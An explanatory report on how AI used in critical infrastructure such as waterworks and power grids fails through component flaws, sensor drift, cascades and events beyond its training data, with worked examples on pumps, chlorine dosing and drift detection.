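# AI in critical infrastructure: component failures, cascades and brittle environments

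## Where AI sits in infrastructure and what can go wrong

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss quickly harms a society, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Governments define it differently. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) counts 11 sectors in the European Union's 2022 directive, from energy and drinking water to space and food. The American list has 16, including dams, chemical plants and emergency services, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. Private companies own and run many of these systems, which often depend on one another.

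Engineers have used machine learning in infrastructure for years, and its role is growing. Machine learning software derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It points out that AI also depends on infrastructure, because it needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. It adds that failure matters more here than in most businesses, because a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power or water, whereas a failed model at a bank may give a customer an unneeded fraud alert.

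The extent of adoption is harder to establish. Deloitte, a consultancy, surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned American utilities in April 2026. All the utilities were piloting or deploying "traditional" AI, and 38 percent were doing the same with agentic AI (software that plans and takes steps on its own), according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. The most mature uses were equipment inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. The survey counts trials together with live systems, so the share of utilities that rely on AI is probably lower. In Britain, RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* also describes limited visibility of where operators have deployed AI and how much they depend on it.

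### One pump and its control loop

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, sensors and controllers that run physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. Its basic unit is the control loop, which a single water pump can illustrate.

Suppose the pump lifts water into a hilltop tank that supplies a town. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a target, or set point, of say four metres, and sends a command to run or stop the pump. The command goes to an actuator, the part that does the physical work, which in this case is the pump's switch and motor. The water level changes, and the sensor measures it again. According to NIST, one cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

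This is a closed loop because the result feeds back into the next decision. A pump that runs on a timer regardless of the water level would be an open loop, and a pump that an operator switches by hand is in manual mode. One loop can also set the target that another follows. For example, software at the waterworks might raise the tank's set point before a hot afternoon.

AI can take over the decision step. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulated test problems for learned controllers, includes one based on the pumps and tanks that supply a residential town. The ordinary controller switches the pumps by fixed rules based on the tank level. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. The program tries a pump setting, a hydraulic simulator calculates how the water responds, and the program receives a score for the outcome.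 Over many rounds, it shifts towards settings that scored well. The benchmark compares the trained controller with the fixed rules, with keeping one particular pump on all the time, and with random switching.

Engineers would not normally run such a controller without safeguards. A runtime shield separately checks a learned controller's commands and blocks or replaces any that would break a safety limit, such as starting the pump when the tank is nearly full. If the AI fails or its output is too uncertain, control passes to a fallback, which could be the old level rules, a safe stop, or a person. Behind both there may be a safety instrumented system, which works independently and shuts equipment down when a physical limit is crossed. For the tank, that could be a separate high-water sensor with its own circuit that cuts power to the pump motor, whatever the controller commands.

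A failure can start at any point in the control loop. The sensor may report the wrong tank level, the controller may make a bad decision from a correct reading, or the motor may not respond. Sharma and Pursiainen sort the results into errors of omission, where a system does not act when it should (the pump stays off and the tank empties), and errors of commission, where it acts when it should not (the pump keeps running and the tank overflows).

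### From field devices to business networks

A real waterworks has hundreds of such loops, with supervisory computers above them and an office network above those. Engineers commonly map these layers with the Purdue Model, which numbers them from 0 (the equipment) to 5 (head office). In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which lists AI uses at each level, some established and some potential. The table below shows these uses alongside the pump example.

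| Purdue level | What sits there | At the waterworks | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Tank sensor, pump motor | Supplies data for training predictive models and for identifying significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | The controller that starts and stops the pump | Lightweight pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
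| 2: local supervisory | Control software and operators' screens for one process or line | The screen that shows the pumping station | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee a whole site, and archives of its data | Years of stored pump readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to support operators' decisions |
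| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office computing | Work orders, budgets, billing | Improving workflows, including with AI agents and language models; analysing OT and office data together for anomalies and threats |

Predictive models, which estimate a quantity or sort readings into classes, are the main type of AI at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from equipment at the lower levels. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible but false answers.

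Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work. A utility could acquire AI at level 1 just by replacing an old controller. This is one reason CISA tells operators to demand that vendors disclose what their devices contain.

### AI that forecasts, AI that advises, AI that acts

The Purdue level shows where an AI system sits but not how directly its output moves equipment, which usually matters more for safety.

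Some AI only makes forecasts. Quartz Solar, built by the non-profit Open Climate Fix, predicts how much power Great Britain's solar panels will generate. It combines satellite images with weather data, updates every minute and forecasts up to 36 hours ahead, according to the National Energy System Operator's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. The operator, known as NESO, balances supply and demand on the British grid, and its control room uses the forecast when deciding how much generating capacity to hold in reserve. The software does not open breakers or start power stations itself.

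Other AI systems advise staff by recommending actions. In a hypothetical example from CISA, a model monitors an industrial generator and must flag likely failures 30 days in advance so that staff can schedule repairs. A false alarm leads the company to replace a working part too early. If the model misses a real fault, the generator breaks down much as it would have without the model, unless staff have since stopped making their own checks.

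Some AI systems control equipment directly. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. Most water treatment plants run at fixed rates, and staff adjust them by hand. But at a small pilot plant in Orange County, California, a digital twin (a running software model of the plant) controls the operating settings and alters the flow as electricity prices change during the day. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) created the twin.

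CISA calls AI that makes recommendations "passive" and AI that exercises control "active". Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through the same approval process as any other change to the plant. With an active system, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the guidance advises limiting active control unless a person is in the loop. It also recommends other safeguards, such as a way to revert to ordinary automation.

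Acting also comes in degrees. Sharma and Pursiainen describe four arrangements:

- Full automation, with no routine human part. They reserve it for routine operation and for jobs such as balancing loads within milliseconds, where people are physically too slow.
- A human on the loop, who supervises and can override.
- A human in the loop, whose approval the system needs before it takes a high-impact action.
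- A human in command, who sets the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds within which the AI operates.

An AI system that needs approval for every action is, in practice, close to an adviser. But when a busy operator accepts advice without checking it, the advice works like a command. A forecast can also do harm without being connected to an actuator. If a solar forecast were far too high, control room staff relying on it could reasonably decide to hold less reserve than the grid needs, and the error would affect the physical grid through their decision.

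### Why operators adopt it

The solar forecast is also one of the better-documented benefits. Forecasters commonly measure accuracy by mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between predicted and actual output, whether the prediction was too high or too low. NESO reports that the model it was using in 2021 had a mean absolute error of 650 megawatts. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, the best model from the project's research phase reduced that by 64 percent, to 233 megawatts.

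The numbers are vaguer for the tool in daily use. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) relays the developer's report that forecasting errors have fallen by half. The developer's own announcement, Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*, applies the halving only to large errors. It also cites a 2.8-fold gain in accuracy, which matches the ratio of 650 to 233 and so probably dates from the research phase. Better forecasts mean the grid needs less backup from fossil-fuel plants. Open Climate Fix puts the saving at £30 million a year, but that figure is an estimate, whereas the improvement in accuracy looks solid.

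Elsewhere, the evidence for AI's benefits comes more from simulations than from measurements. RAND simulated one very cold week in Europe and found that the cruise-control software for buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 percent, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. In wastewater treatment, *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a 2026 review of plants that clean water through fine membranes, warns against confusing confirmed energy savings with projected ones. The savings that researchers have confirmed at full-scale plants came from conventional feedback control, while the projected savings come from simulations and pilot experiments, where it is not always clear that they are due to machine learning.

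### Two sources of risk

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues AI hazards for people who write safety standards. It defines a risk source as an element that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk. Two of its entries describe how AI can fail by accident inside infrastructure.

One entry in the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues concerns component failures when infrastructure relies on general-purpose AI, meaning a model that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks, such as a large language model. Systems that run on the model inherit the flaws in its architecture or training, and an unusual input can expose them. In the catalogue's example, an adversarial keyword, one chosen to cause trouble, makes a chemical plant's scheduling software fail, which stops critical processes such as cooling and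 mixing. The same kind of failure can also happen by accident, in rare cases the developers did not foresee. Read strictly, the entry fits the business systems in the Purdue Model better than the physical equipment, since most AI near the equipment is narrow. But Gipiškis and colleagues say their entries can apply to narrower systems too. For example, if one vendor sells a small predictive model to fifty utilities, all fifty receive the same flaws.

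The other entry is "AI systems interacting with brittle environments". Gipiškis and colleagues use this phrase for AI that relies on physical sensors and data sources that drift over time, usually in physical settings that nobody has digitized. Their example is a traffic-violation detector that fails to detect violations after the weather slightly shifts its camera.

Sensor drift is a slow change in a sensor's readings while the thing it measures stays the same. If the tank sensor reads too high by an extra two centimetres each month, after a year the controller will hold the water at 3.76 metres while every screen shows 4.00. Drift is one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new housing estate that changes the town's demand for water would be another cause, even if every sensor worked perfectly.

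An AI system's surroundings can also break suddenly. A flood can knock out a sensor, a valve can jam, or a storm can take half the network offline in an afternoon. From here on, "brittle environment" therefore covers sudden failures as well as slow drift. It means a setting whose sensors, equipment or conditions can change or break in ways that give an AI system inputs it was not built for. Developers try to limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. For the pump controller, the domain might require that both the tank sensor and the backup pump are in service and that demand stays within the range of the past five years. Noticing in time that the plant has left the domain is harder than writing down these conditions.

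### How a local fault becomes a large one

A town can live with one bad pump controller. Three further terms describe how a fault grows beyond that.

A **cascading failure** causes other parts to fail by shifting load onto them or cutting off something they depend on. In an example from NIST, a grid operator loses its microwave communications, which forces a large generating unit offline. A substation then loses power, the imbalance spreads into a wide blackout, and water treatment and fuel pipelines lose electricity.

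A **common-mode failure** occurs when several components fail from a shared cause, rather than one bringing down another. If twenty towns use the same pump model and it handles a freak heatwave badly, all twenty tanks can run low on the same day, even though no pipe or cable connects them.

**Tight coupling** is a link between parts so direct and fast that there is little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading. A pump that feeds a town's taps directly is tightly coupled to them, whereas a full tank in between gives the town some hours to repair the pump before the taps run dry.

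AI affects all three, though its effect on coupling is easy to miss. CISA lists a higher risk of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions" among the effects of relying on AI for decisions in industrial plants. One reason is that automated decisions leave people less time to step in. Another is that AI can reduce slack, which produces both the savings and the risk. A better solar forecast saves money because the grid operator can hold less in reserve, and a pump controller could save money by letting the tank run lower until electricity gets cheap. The spare capacity isn't needed on an ordinary day, but if the forecast is badly wrong, there is less of it to absorb the error. For safety, the size of the rare large misses therefore matters more than the average error.

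## Drifting sensors and ageing equipment

An AI system's accuracy is measured at one plant over one period. If the plant later changes, accuracy can fall even though the software stays the same. CISA lists this "model drift" among the known risks of AI in operational technology (OT). Sudden, unfamiliar events can also make a model fail, but slow change is easier to miss because each day looks much like the one before.

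### How a plant moves away from its model

Sensor drift usually has an ordinary physical cause. *Gradient descent–based linear regression*, a study of a wastewater treatment plant in an industrial zone in Kayseri, Turkey, reports that biofilm (a slime of microbes), particles and harsh chemicals make instruments unreliable until someone repairs or replaces them. Sensors also drift as their own components deteriorate. *Portable Sensing Systems in Biological and Chemical Analyses*, a review of portable instruments, lists degrading electrodes, exhausted reagents and swelling membranes among the causes of drift.

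Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, distinguish zero-point drift, which adds a fixed amount to every reading, from range drift, which multiplies every reading by a fixed factor. With a zero-point drift of 8 centimetres, the waterworks' tank sensor reads 8 centimetres too high at any level. With a range drift of 2 percent, it reads 8 centimetres too high when the water is four metres deep but only 2 centimetres too high at one metre, so a technician who checks it when the tank is nearly empty could miss the fault.

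Repairs can also make a model less accurate. Suppose a flow meter has read 4 percent low for years, and a model was trained on those readings. When staff install an accurate meter, the flow values the model receives jump by about 4 percent, and its output may get worse even though the data have improved.

The process itself also changes, which can shift a model's inputs even when every sensor works. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of membrane treatment, mentions ageing membranes, seasonal changes in the incoming water and new cleaning chemicals. Data from the same season in an earlier year may also be a poor guide. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026), which uses sensor logs from a water treatment plant to prepare learned controllers, left the use of such data out of its experiments because sensor drift or changing plant conditions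 could mean that the two seasons no longer match.

Some readings arrive late or not at all, and the effect depends largely on what the software substitutes for them. If it enters zero for a missing chlorine reading, a controller will dose chlorine at the maximum rate. Holding the last value is safer for a few minutes but becomes riskier over a few hours. Short gaps seem manageable when the software detects them. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) hid recent readings from a learned simulator in 64 test periods. A short outage of one sensor raised the error for ammonium by 2.2 percent, and the longest outage, across several sensors, raised the error for nitrate by 9.6 percent. A broken sensor that keeps sending its last value is worse, because the software has no gap to detect.

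Delays matter most when AI takes part in control. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, and that moving supervisory software to the cloud may add delay. Some data are unavoidably late, and Zong and colleagues estimate that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining take hours or days. In the meantime, plants use "soft sensors", models that estimate a quantity such as concentration from other measurements, but these degrade like any other model.

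Old equipment makes these problems harder to sort out. Many plants run on older devices without standard data formats, and CISA also cites proprietary protocols, the large number of suppliers and the separation between OT and office networks as obstacles. Someone has to work out which instrument each of several thousand cryptic labels refers to, and what units it uses. If a replacement controller reports flow in cubic metres per hour where the old one used litres per second, every flow value becomes 3.6 times larger even though the actual flow is the same.

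Chahine and Noura (2026) ran into a mild version of the labelling problem in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*. Their software reads a building's BRICK file, a standardized description of its equipment, to work out which sensors to compare. This worked for one ventilation system. For another, the names in the file matched none of the column headings in the data, so the software had to pick out temperature sensors by the endings of their names. That data came from a tidy public research dataset with about 30 variables, and data from a forty-year-old waterworks is likely to be messier.

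### What a low average error guarantees

Simple mathematics shows how much of its tested accuracy a model can keep after such changes. The training distribution, p, gives the probability of each combination of inputs and correct answer in the conditions that produced the training data. The distribution in use is q. Xie and Tummala (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, point out that drift can change the mix of inputs, written p(x), or the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer, written p(y|x). A hot summer changes the mix, while a drifting sensor changes the relationship because the same reading now goes with a different physical state.

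Next, score each of the model's outputs with a loss, a number from 0 for a perfect answer to M for the worst possible one. The average losses under the two distributions then obey

|average loss under q − average loss under p| ≤ M × TV(p, q)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between p and q in the probability of any one set of situations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

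The difference between the two averages is the sum, over all situations, of the loss multiplied by (q − p). Only situations that are more common under q can increase this sum. Their extra probability adds up to exactly TV, and each unit of it adds at most M to the sum, so the average loss can rise by at most M × TV. Swapping p and q gives the same limit on how far it can fall.

Suppose a model labels each hour at a pumping station as normal or faulty, with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It mislabels 2 percent of hours in training conditions. Later, 10 percent of hours come from conditions absent from the training data, and the rest are as before. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and the formula caps the error rate at 12 percent. The actual rate could range from 1.8 percent, if the model labels all the new hours correctly, to 11.8 percent, if it mislabels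 them all.

The formula therefore guarantees that a small shift, measured this way, cannot ruin the model's average performance. It does not predict how much harm a shift will do, and it sets no limit for individual hours. A model could stay well within the limit on average and still fail in the one hour when a pumping station floods.

The formula also has two practical weaknesses. First, TV distance doesn't measure how far readings have moved. If a well-regulated reading always stays between 0.95 and 1.05, an offset of 0.2 leaves no overlap between old and new readings. TV is then 1, and the formula only places the loss between 0 and M, which was already known. The second weakness, more serious for operators, is that the distance has to cover inputs and correct answers together, but day to day a plant usually has only the inputs. The distribution of inputs can stay the same while the correct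 answers for them change.

The estimated loss under p may also be too low. Xie and Tummala trained models to forecast the energy use of ten buildings. When they tested the models on hours drawn at random from the same period as the training data, the models explained 90 to 99 percent of the variation. When they tested in date order, on later periods, the models explained only 24 to 34 percent. Neighbouring hours are so similar that the training data partly revealed the values in the random test.

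### A chlorine reading that never changes

A hypothetical waterworks treats 10 million litres a day. A controller doses chlorine to hold a sensor's reading at 1.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The water uses up 0.5 mg/L before it reaches the sensor, so the plant adds 1.5 mg/L, or 15 kilograms a day. The sensor then starts to drift, reading 0.02 mg/L lower each week.

After the first week, the sensor would show 0.98 if the dose stayed the same, so the controller adds chlorine until the reading returns to 1.0. The true level is then 1.02. This repeats every week, so after w weeks the true level is 1.0 + 0.02 × w.

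| Week | Sensor reading (mg/L) | True level (mg/L) | Chlorine used per day (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 16.6 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 18.2 |
| 26 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 20.2 |

After half a year the water contains 52 percent more chlorine than intended, but the sensor still reads 1.0 mg/L. An alarm on the reading will never go off because the controller keeps the reading at 1.0, and the better it does this, the better the fault is hidden. Drift in the other direction would be worse for public health. If the sensor read 0.02 mg/L higher each week, the true level would fall to 0.48 mg/L over the same period, weakening disinfection while the reading stayed at 1.0.

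A smarter controller would not help if its only sensor had drifted. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about robots. Until the gripper touches an object, a constant offset in the measured position gives the robot's software exactly the same inputs as if the object had actually moved. Rapid random noise is easier to handle because the software can average it out over several readings.

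The fault does show up in the last column of the table, where chlorine use rises by about a third while the volume of water and the reading stay the same. The rise is a good reason to test a sample by hand with a separate instrument, though it doesn't prove there is a fault, because warmer or dirtier water also uses up more chlorine. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

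Chahine and Noura measured this hiding effect in simulated data from an air-handling unit, the machine that heats or cools a building's air supply. The data cover a year at one-minute intervals, with the supply-air temperature sensor reading 2 or 4°C too high or too low. The biased sensor's readings stayed within their usual range. A standard physical check, which compares the temperature of mixed air with the temperatures of the streams that feed it, did no better than chance at detecting the fault. But the correlation between supply-air and mixed-air temperature changed from −0.33 without a fault to +0.96 when the supply-air sensor read 4°C low.

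Chahine and Noura trained a model for each temperature sensor to predict its value from the other measurements, and flagged any day when a prediction was unusually far off. This caught 83 percent of days with the mildest fault, a reading 2°C too high, with no false alarms. Identifying the faulty sensor was harder, and for the 2°C faults the method ranked a healthy neighbouring sensor as the most suspicious and the faulty one second. They tested only constant offsets in simulated buildings, so gradual drift in a real building could be more difficult to diagnose.

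### How much damage drift does

Experiments disagree widely about how much sensor drift increases models' errors. The most alarming results come from Xie and Tummala, who took six models that make forecasts for buildings and corrupted their inputs with random noise, spikes and dropouts, and calibration drift that accumulated over time. At the highest setting, random noise raised the models' errors by 6 to 27 percent, while drift raised them by 327 to 586 percent.

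Those drift figures need some caution because they barely change with the size of the drift. For the most accurate model, the increase was 488 percent at every setting. Xie and Tummala conclude that the failure is structural. The figures are probably so similar because all six models build on decision trees, which give the same output for any input beyond the edge of their training range, and because even the mildest drift soon pushed the inputs past that edge. The experiment is good evidence that such models cannot handle readings that keep moving in one direction, but much weaker evidence about how they handle a small offset that staff correct after a month.

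The effect was smaller in a gentler test, in which *Learning to Transmit* (2026) added a steadily growing error to a temperature signal from a Chicago weather station. The average error of its prediction model roughly doubled. A version that continually adjusted to new data reduced that error by 12 to 18 percent, which left most of the increase.

At the other extreme, Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, found almost no harm from sensor drift. The study simulated 20 building zones over 30 days, with a controller that increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. A second controller received the true values for comparison. With ordinary drift, the two disagreed on 2.6 percent of decisions. With eight times as much drift, they disagreed on 7 percent, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly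 differed. Smoothing the readings, a common remedy for bad data, increased the disagreement because it delayed the controller's response.

Saad Saoud's controller used a fixed rule rather than a learned model, but the type of drift probably matters more. The simulated error varied randomly up and down, so unnecessary ventilation at one time roughly offset missing ventilation at another. The chlorine sensor drifts in only one direction, so its errors don't offset each other. Saad Saoud acknowledges that a persistent bias may do more damage and proposes testing it next. For an operator, the direction and persistence of an error may matter more than its size on any given day.

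### How drift detectors work

Detectors look for small deviations that persist. One of the standard methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At the waterworks, it could run on chlorine use. Each week, software compares the actual dose with the dose it would expect for that volume and type of water. It subtracts a small allowance for normal variation and adds the remainder to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

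new total = max(0, old total + excess − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.05 mg/L and an alarm limit of 0.3 mg/L, the total stays at zero for two weeks and then grows at an increasing rate: 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25, 0.36. The alarm goes off in week 8, when the true chlorine level is 1.16 mg/L. A plain alarm set to trigger when a single week's excess passes 0.3 mg/L would not go off until week 16. The choice of signal is essential because the same calculation on the sensor reading would stay at zero forever.

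In *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems*, Mohandas Sivakumar, Segers and colleagues (2026) tested CUSUM and similar methods on data from five environmental monitors in Brussels. They predicted each sensor's value from the others on the same device and tracked the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. This reliably detected artificial drift in temperature, humidity, carbon monoxide and fine particles. It worked less well for light, air pressure and volatile organic compounds, which were harder to predict from the other sensors. As with the air-handling unit, an alarm showed that the sensors no longer agreed, but not which one was wrong.

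Another approach compares a reference window of data, from a period known to be good, with a window from the recent past. A longer recent window gives fewer false alarms but delays detection. The reference window has to stay fixed, because if it moves forward each week, the chlorine sensor's drift between windows never exceeds 0.02 mg/L and the detector will probably miss it.

Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, used window comparison for the harder task of telling a faulty chlorine sensor from contaminated water. Contaminants such as arsenite react with chlorine and lower its level, so either problem can cause a low reading. The team simulated two water networks and trained its models on six months of normal data. In a second six months, some sensors read 2 percent low and there were two periods of contamination. The method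 treats a moderate difference between windows as drift and a large one as contamination.

The detection method beat three others overall. In the four scenarios where the team also tried to locate the contamination, it missed 7 to 34 readings that it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 122 to 266. Li and colleagues think the sensor drift probably caused the false alarms. They also chose the best thresholds for each scenario by experiment, which a utility could not do for contamination that hasn't happened yet.

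False alarms add up across a whole plant. Suppose a utility checks 200 sensors every day with a detector that wrongly flags a healthy sensor 1 percent of the time. The detector will raise about 730 false alarms a year. If each sensor develops a real fault once every two years, there will be 100 real faults a year, so only about one alarm in eight will be genuine even if the detector catches every fault. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real events in this way.

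One remedy is to wait until the deviation has persisted for several windows in a row, a rule of thumb that *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) gives for deciding when to retrain. This filters out isolated blips but is less effective against a hot summer, which can raise chlorine demand for weeks. In the CUSUM example, a steady extra demand of 0.1 mg/L would set off the alarm in week 7 even if the sensor were healthy.

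### Retraining can build the error in

The obvious response to drift is to retrain the model, either on a schedule or after an alarm, and this can work well. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) predicted the quality of sintered iron ore with a model that updated itself both routinely and when it detected drift. Its error clearly rose without the drift-triggered updates, while the routine updates made only a small difference.

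But retraining assumes that the new data are right. At the waterworks in week 26, a reading of 1.0 goes with a dose of about 20 kilograms a day. If an engineer retrains the model of expected chlorine use on the past month's records, 20 kilograms becomes normal. The excess, which was the only evidence of the fault, drops almost to zero and the alarm stops, while the water still contains 1.52 mg/L. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* warns that continuous retraining can carry sensor errors into a model or gradually move it outside its validated range. Li and colleagues' contamination detector, which retrains after a drift alarm, could in principle have the same problem if it misclassified mild contamination as drift.

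The model therefore needs new data if the water has changed, but if the sensor has changed, it needs recalibrating and the model may be fine. The plant's ordinary data often fit both explanations, so someone has to take an independent measurement before deciding.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sets out a strict procedure for automated laboratories. After a drift alarm, the laboratory pauses its optimization, quarantines all data since the last valid check, recalibrates, and measures known reference samples again before it resumes. A waterworks can't pause the water supply, so it would need a fallback, such as dosing in fixed proportion to flow. It would also have to quarantine more data if checks were infrequent. If staff last verified the chlorine sensor six months ago, all its data since then are suspect. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) proposes setting each sensor's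 calibration interval according to how uncertain its corrected readings have become, so that technicians focus on the least trustworthy sensors.

Zong and colleagues avoid retraining. They keep the original model frozen, which preserves its validation, and use a language model to infer from maintenance records and shift logs what has probably changed. Separate software combines this inference with incoming measurements and corrects the frozen model's output by a limited amount, or not at all if the evidence is weak. The method cut average error by more than 20 percent in the main tests, on a mineral-thickening process and a public dataset on penicillin production. It depends on usable records, so it would help little at a plant where nobody recorded a sensor replacement.

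## Events the AI was not built for

In a flood, a record heatwave or a road closure, an AI system's inputs can stop resembling its training data within minutes, and the system still has to produce an output. By contrast, staff have months to catch the fault when a chlorine sensor drifts.

### Design domains and training data

A driverless car's operational design domain covers conditions such as area, road type, speed and weather, and it can have legal force. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told another state regulator that on 21 November 2025 the DMV had approved a larger domain that added San Diego, Sacramento and other places.

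The training data impose a second, unwritten limit. A car's design domain may include freeways at night even though its training data contain few examples of a freeway with half its lanes closed.

It is hard to decide whether an input lies outside the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) discuss two definitions in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The simpler one compares each variable with its range in the training data. With two variables, these ranges form a rectangle on a chart. The other definition uses the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the data points. The hull excludes the rectangle's empty corners, where each value is familiar but the combination is new. But with many variables, the hull becomes impractical to compute, and nearly every new input probably falls outside it.

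Before Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024, the northward wind and the humidity were both high for the region but within their past ranges, so an alarm for out-of-range values of either one would not have gone off. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that the combination was unprecedented and brought nearly twice as much rain as any 12-hour period in the region's training data.

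### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A trained model is a formula that returns an output for any numbers it receives. Training fits the formula to a set of examples. When an input is far from those examples, the output depends on whatever shape the formula happens to have there.

Suppose the waterworks uses a model to judge pump bearings from their vibration, v, in millimetres per second. Healthy bearings in the training data vibrated at about 3 or 4, and faulty ones at 6 or 7. The trained model is

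probability of a fault = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(v − 5)))

Suppose a model uses a formula to estimate the chance that a bearing is faulty from its vibration. The formula gives a 12 percent chance of a fault at a vibration of 4, and 88 percent at 6. Then the sensor cable breaks and the reading drops to 0. The estimated chance of a fault falls to 0.005 percent, so the model assigns this bearing a higher probability of being healthy than it did any healthy bearing in its training data. The formula gives more extreme probabilities the further a reading is from the dividing line between healthy and faulty, and a meaningless reading can be far from that line. The model also can't output "neither", because its probabilities for "healthy" and "faulty" must add up to 100 percent. Many neural networks that sort inputs into classes end in a formula of this kind.

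### Failing to act and acting wrongly

The broken cable leads to an error of omission, because the model raises no alarm when it should. Stopping a healthy pump would be an error of commission. Sharma and Pursiainen expect a system that has no adequate rules for the conditions it is in to do nothing, fall back on brittle routines, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often each happens.

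How a system fails in an unfamiliar event probably depends largely on what it does by default. A fault detector stays silent unless something triggers it, so it tends to miss an unfamiliar fault, which is an error of omission. A car on a freeway is already moving, so if its software does not recognise an obstacle, it drives on, which is an error of commission. This affects the choice of backup, because a separate alarm can make up for an omission, but only something able to block or override the system can stop a wrong action.

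### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting offers some of the best evidence on how AI handles unfamiliar events, because researchers can check millions of forecasts against what happened. It also matters to the grid, because temperature drives demand, and wind and sunshine determine much of the supply.

AI weather models typically predict the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such model, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any it had trained on. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the historical record.

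The full training set was a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2015. The team made a second set by removing every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. It also shrank the data by a quarter, so the team made a control set of the same size by removing random samples while keeping the strong storms. Two further sets lacked strong storms in only one ocean each, the western Pacific in one set and the North Atlantic in the other. The team trained five networks on each of the five sets.

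The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. Networks that had trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Networks that had trained on no strong storms produced forecasts that barely got below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with the storm already strong, they predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in their training data. The smaller training set was not the problem, because the control group did about as well as the group with the full data.

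The same networks forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the defect.

Networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better there than networks whose data lacked them everywhere. The later study of Dubai found something similar. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The actual figure was 60, and the previous maximum in the region's training data was 33. A third model, FuXi, forecast less than the old maximum. Sun and colleagues attribute the two successes to "translocation", meaning that the models learned from equally heavy storms of the same type elsewhere in the world. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms nearby.

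An event that breaks a local record is not always new to a model trained on global data, which may include similar events from other regions. Many infrastructure models lack such data. For example, a demand model trained only on one utility's data cannot learn from heatwaves in other regions.

### Record-breaking weather in the 2026 comparisons

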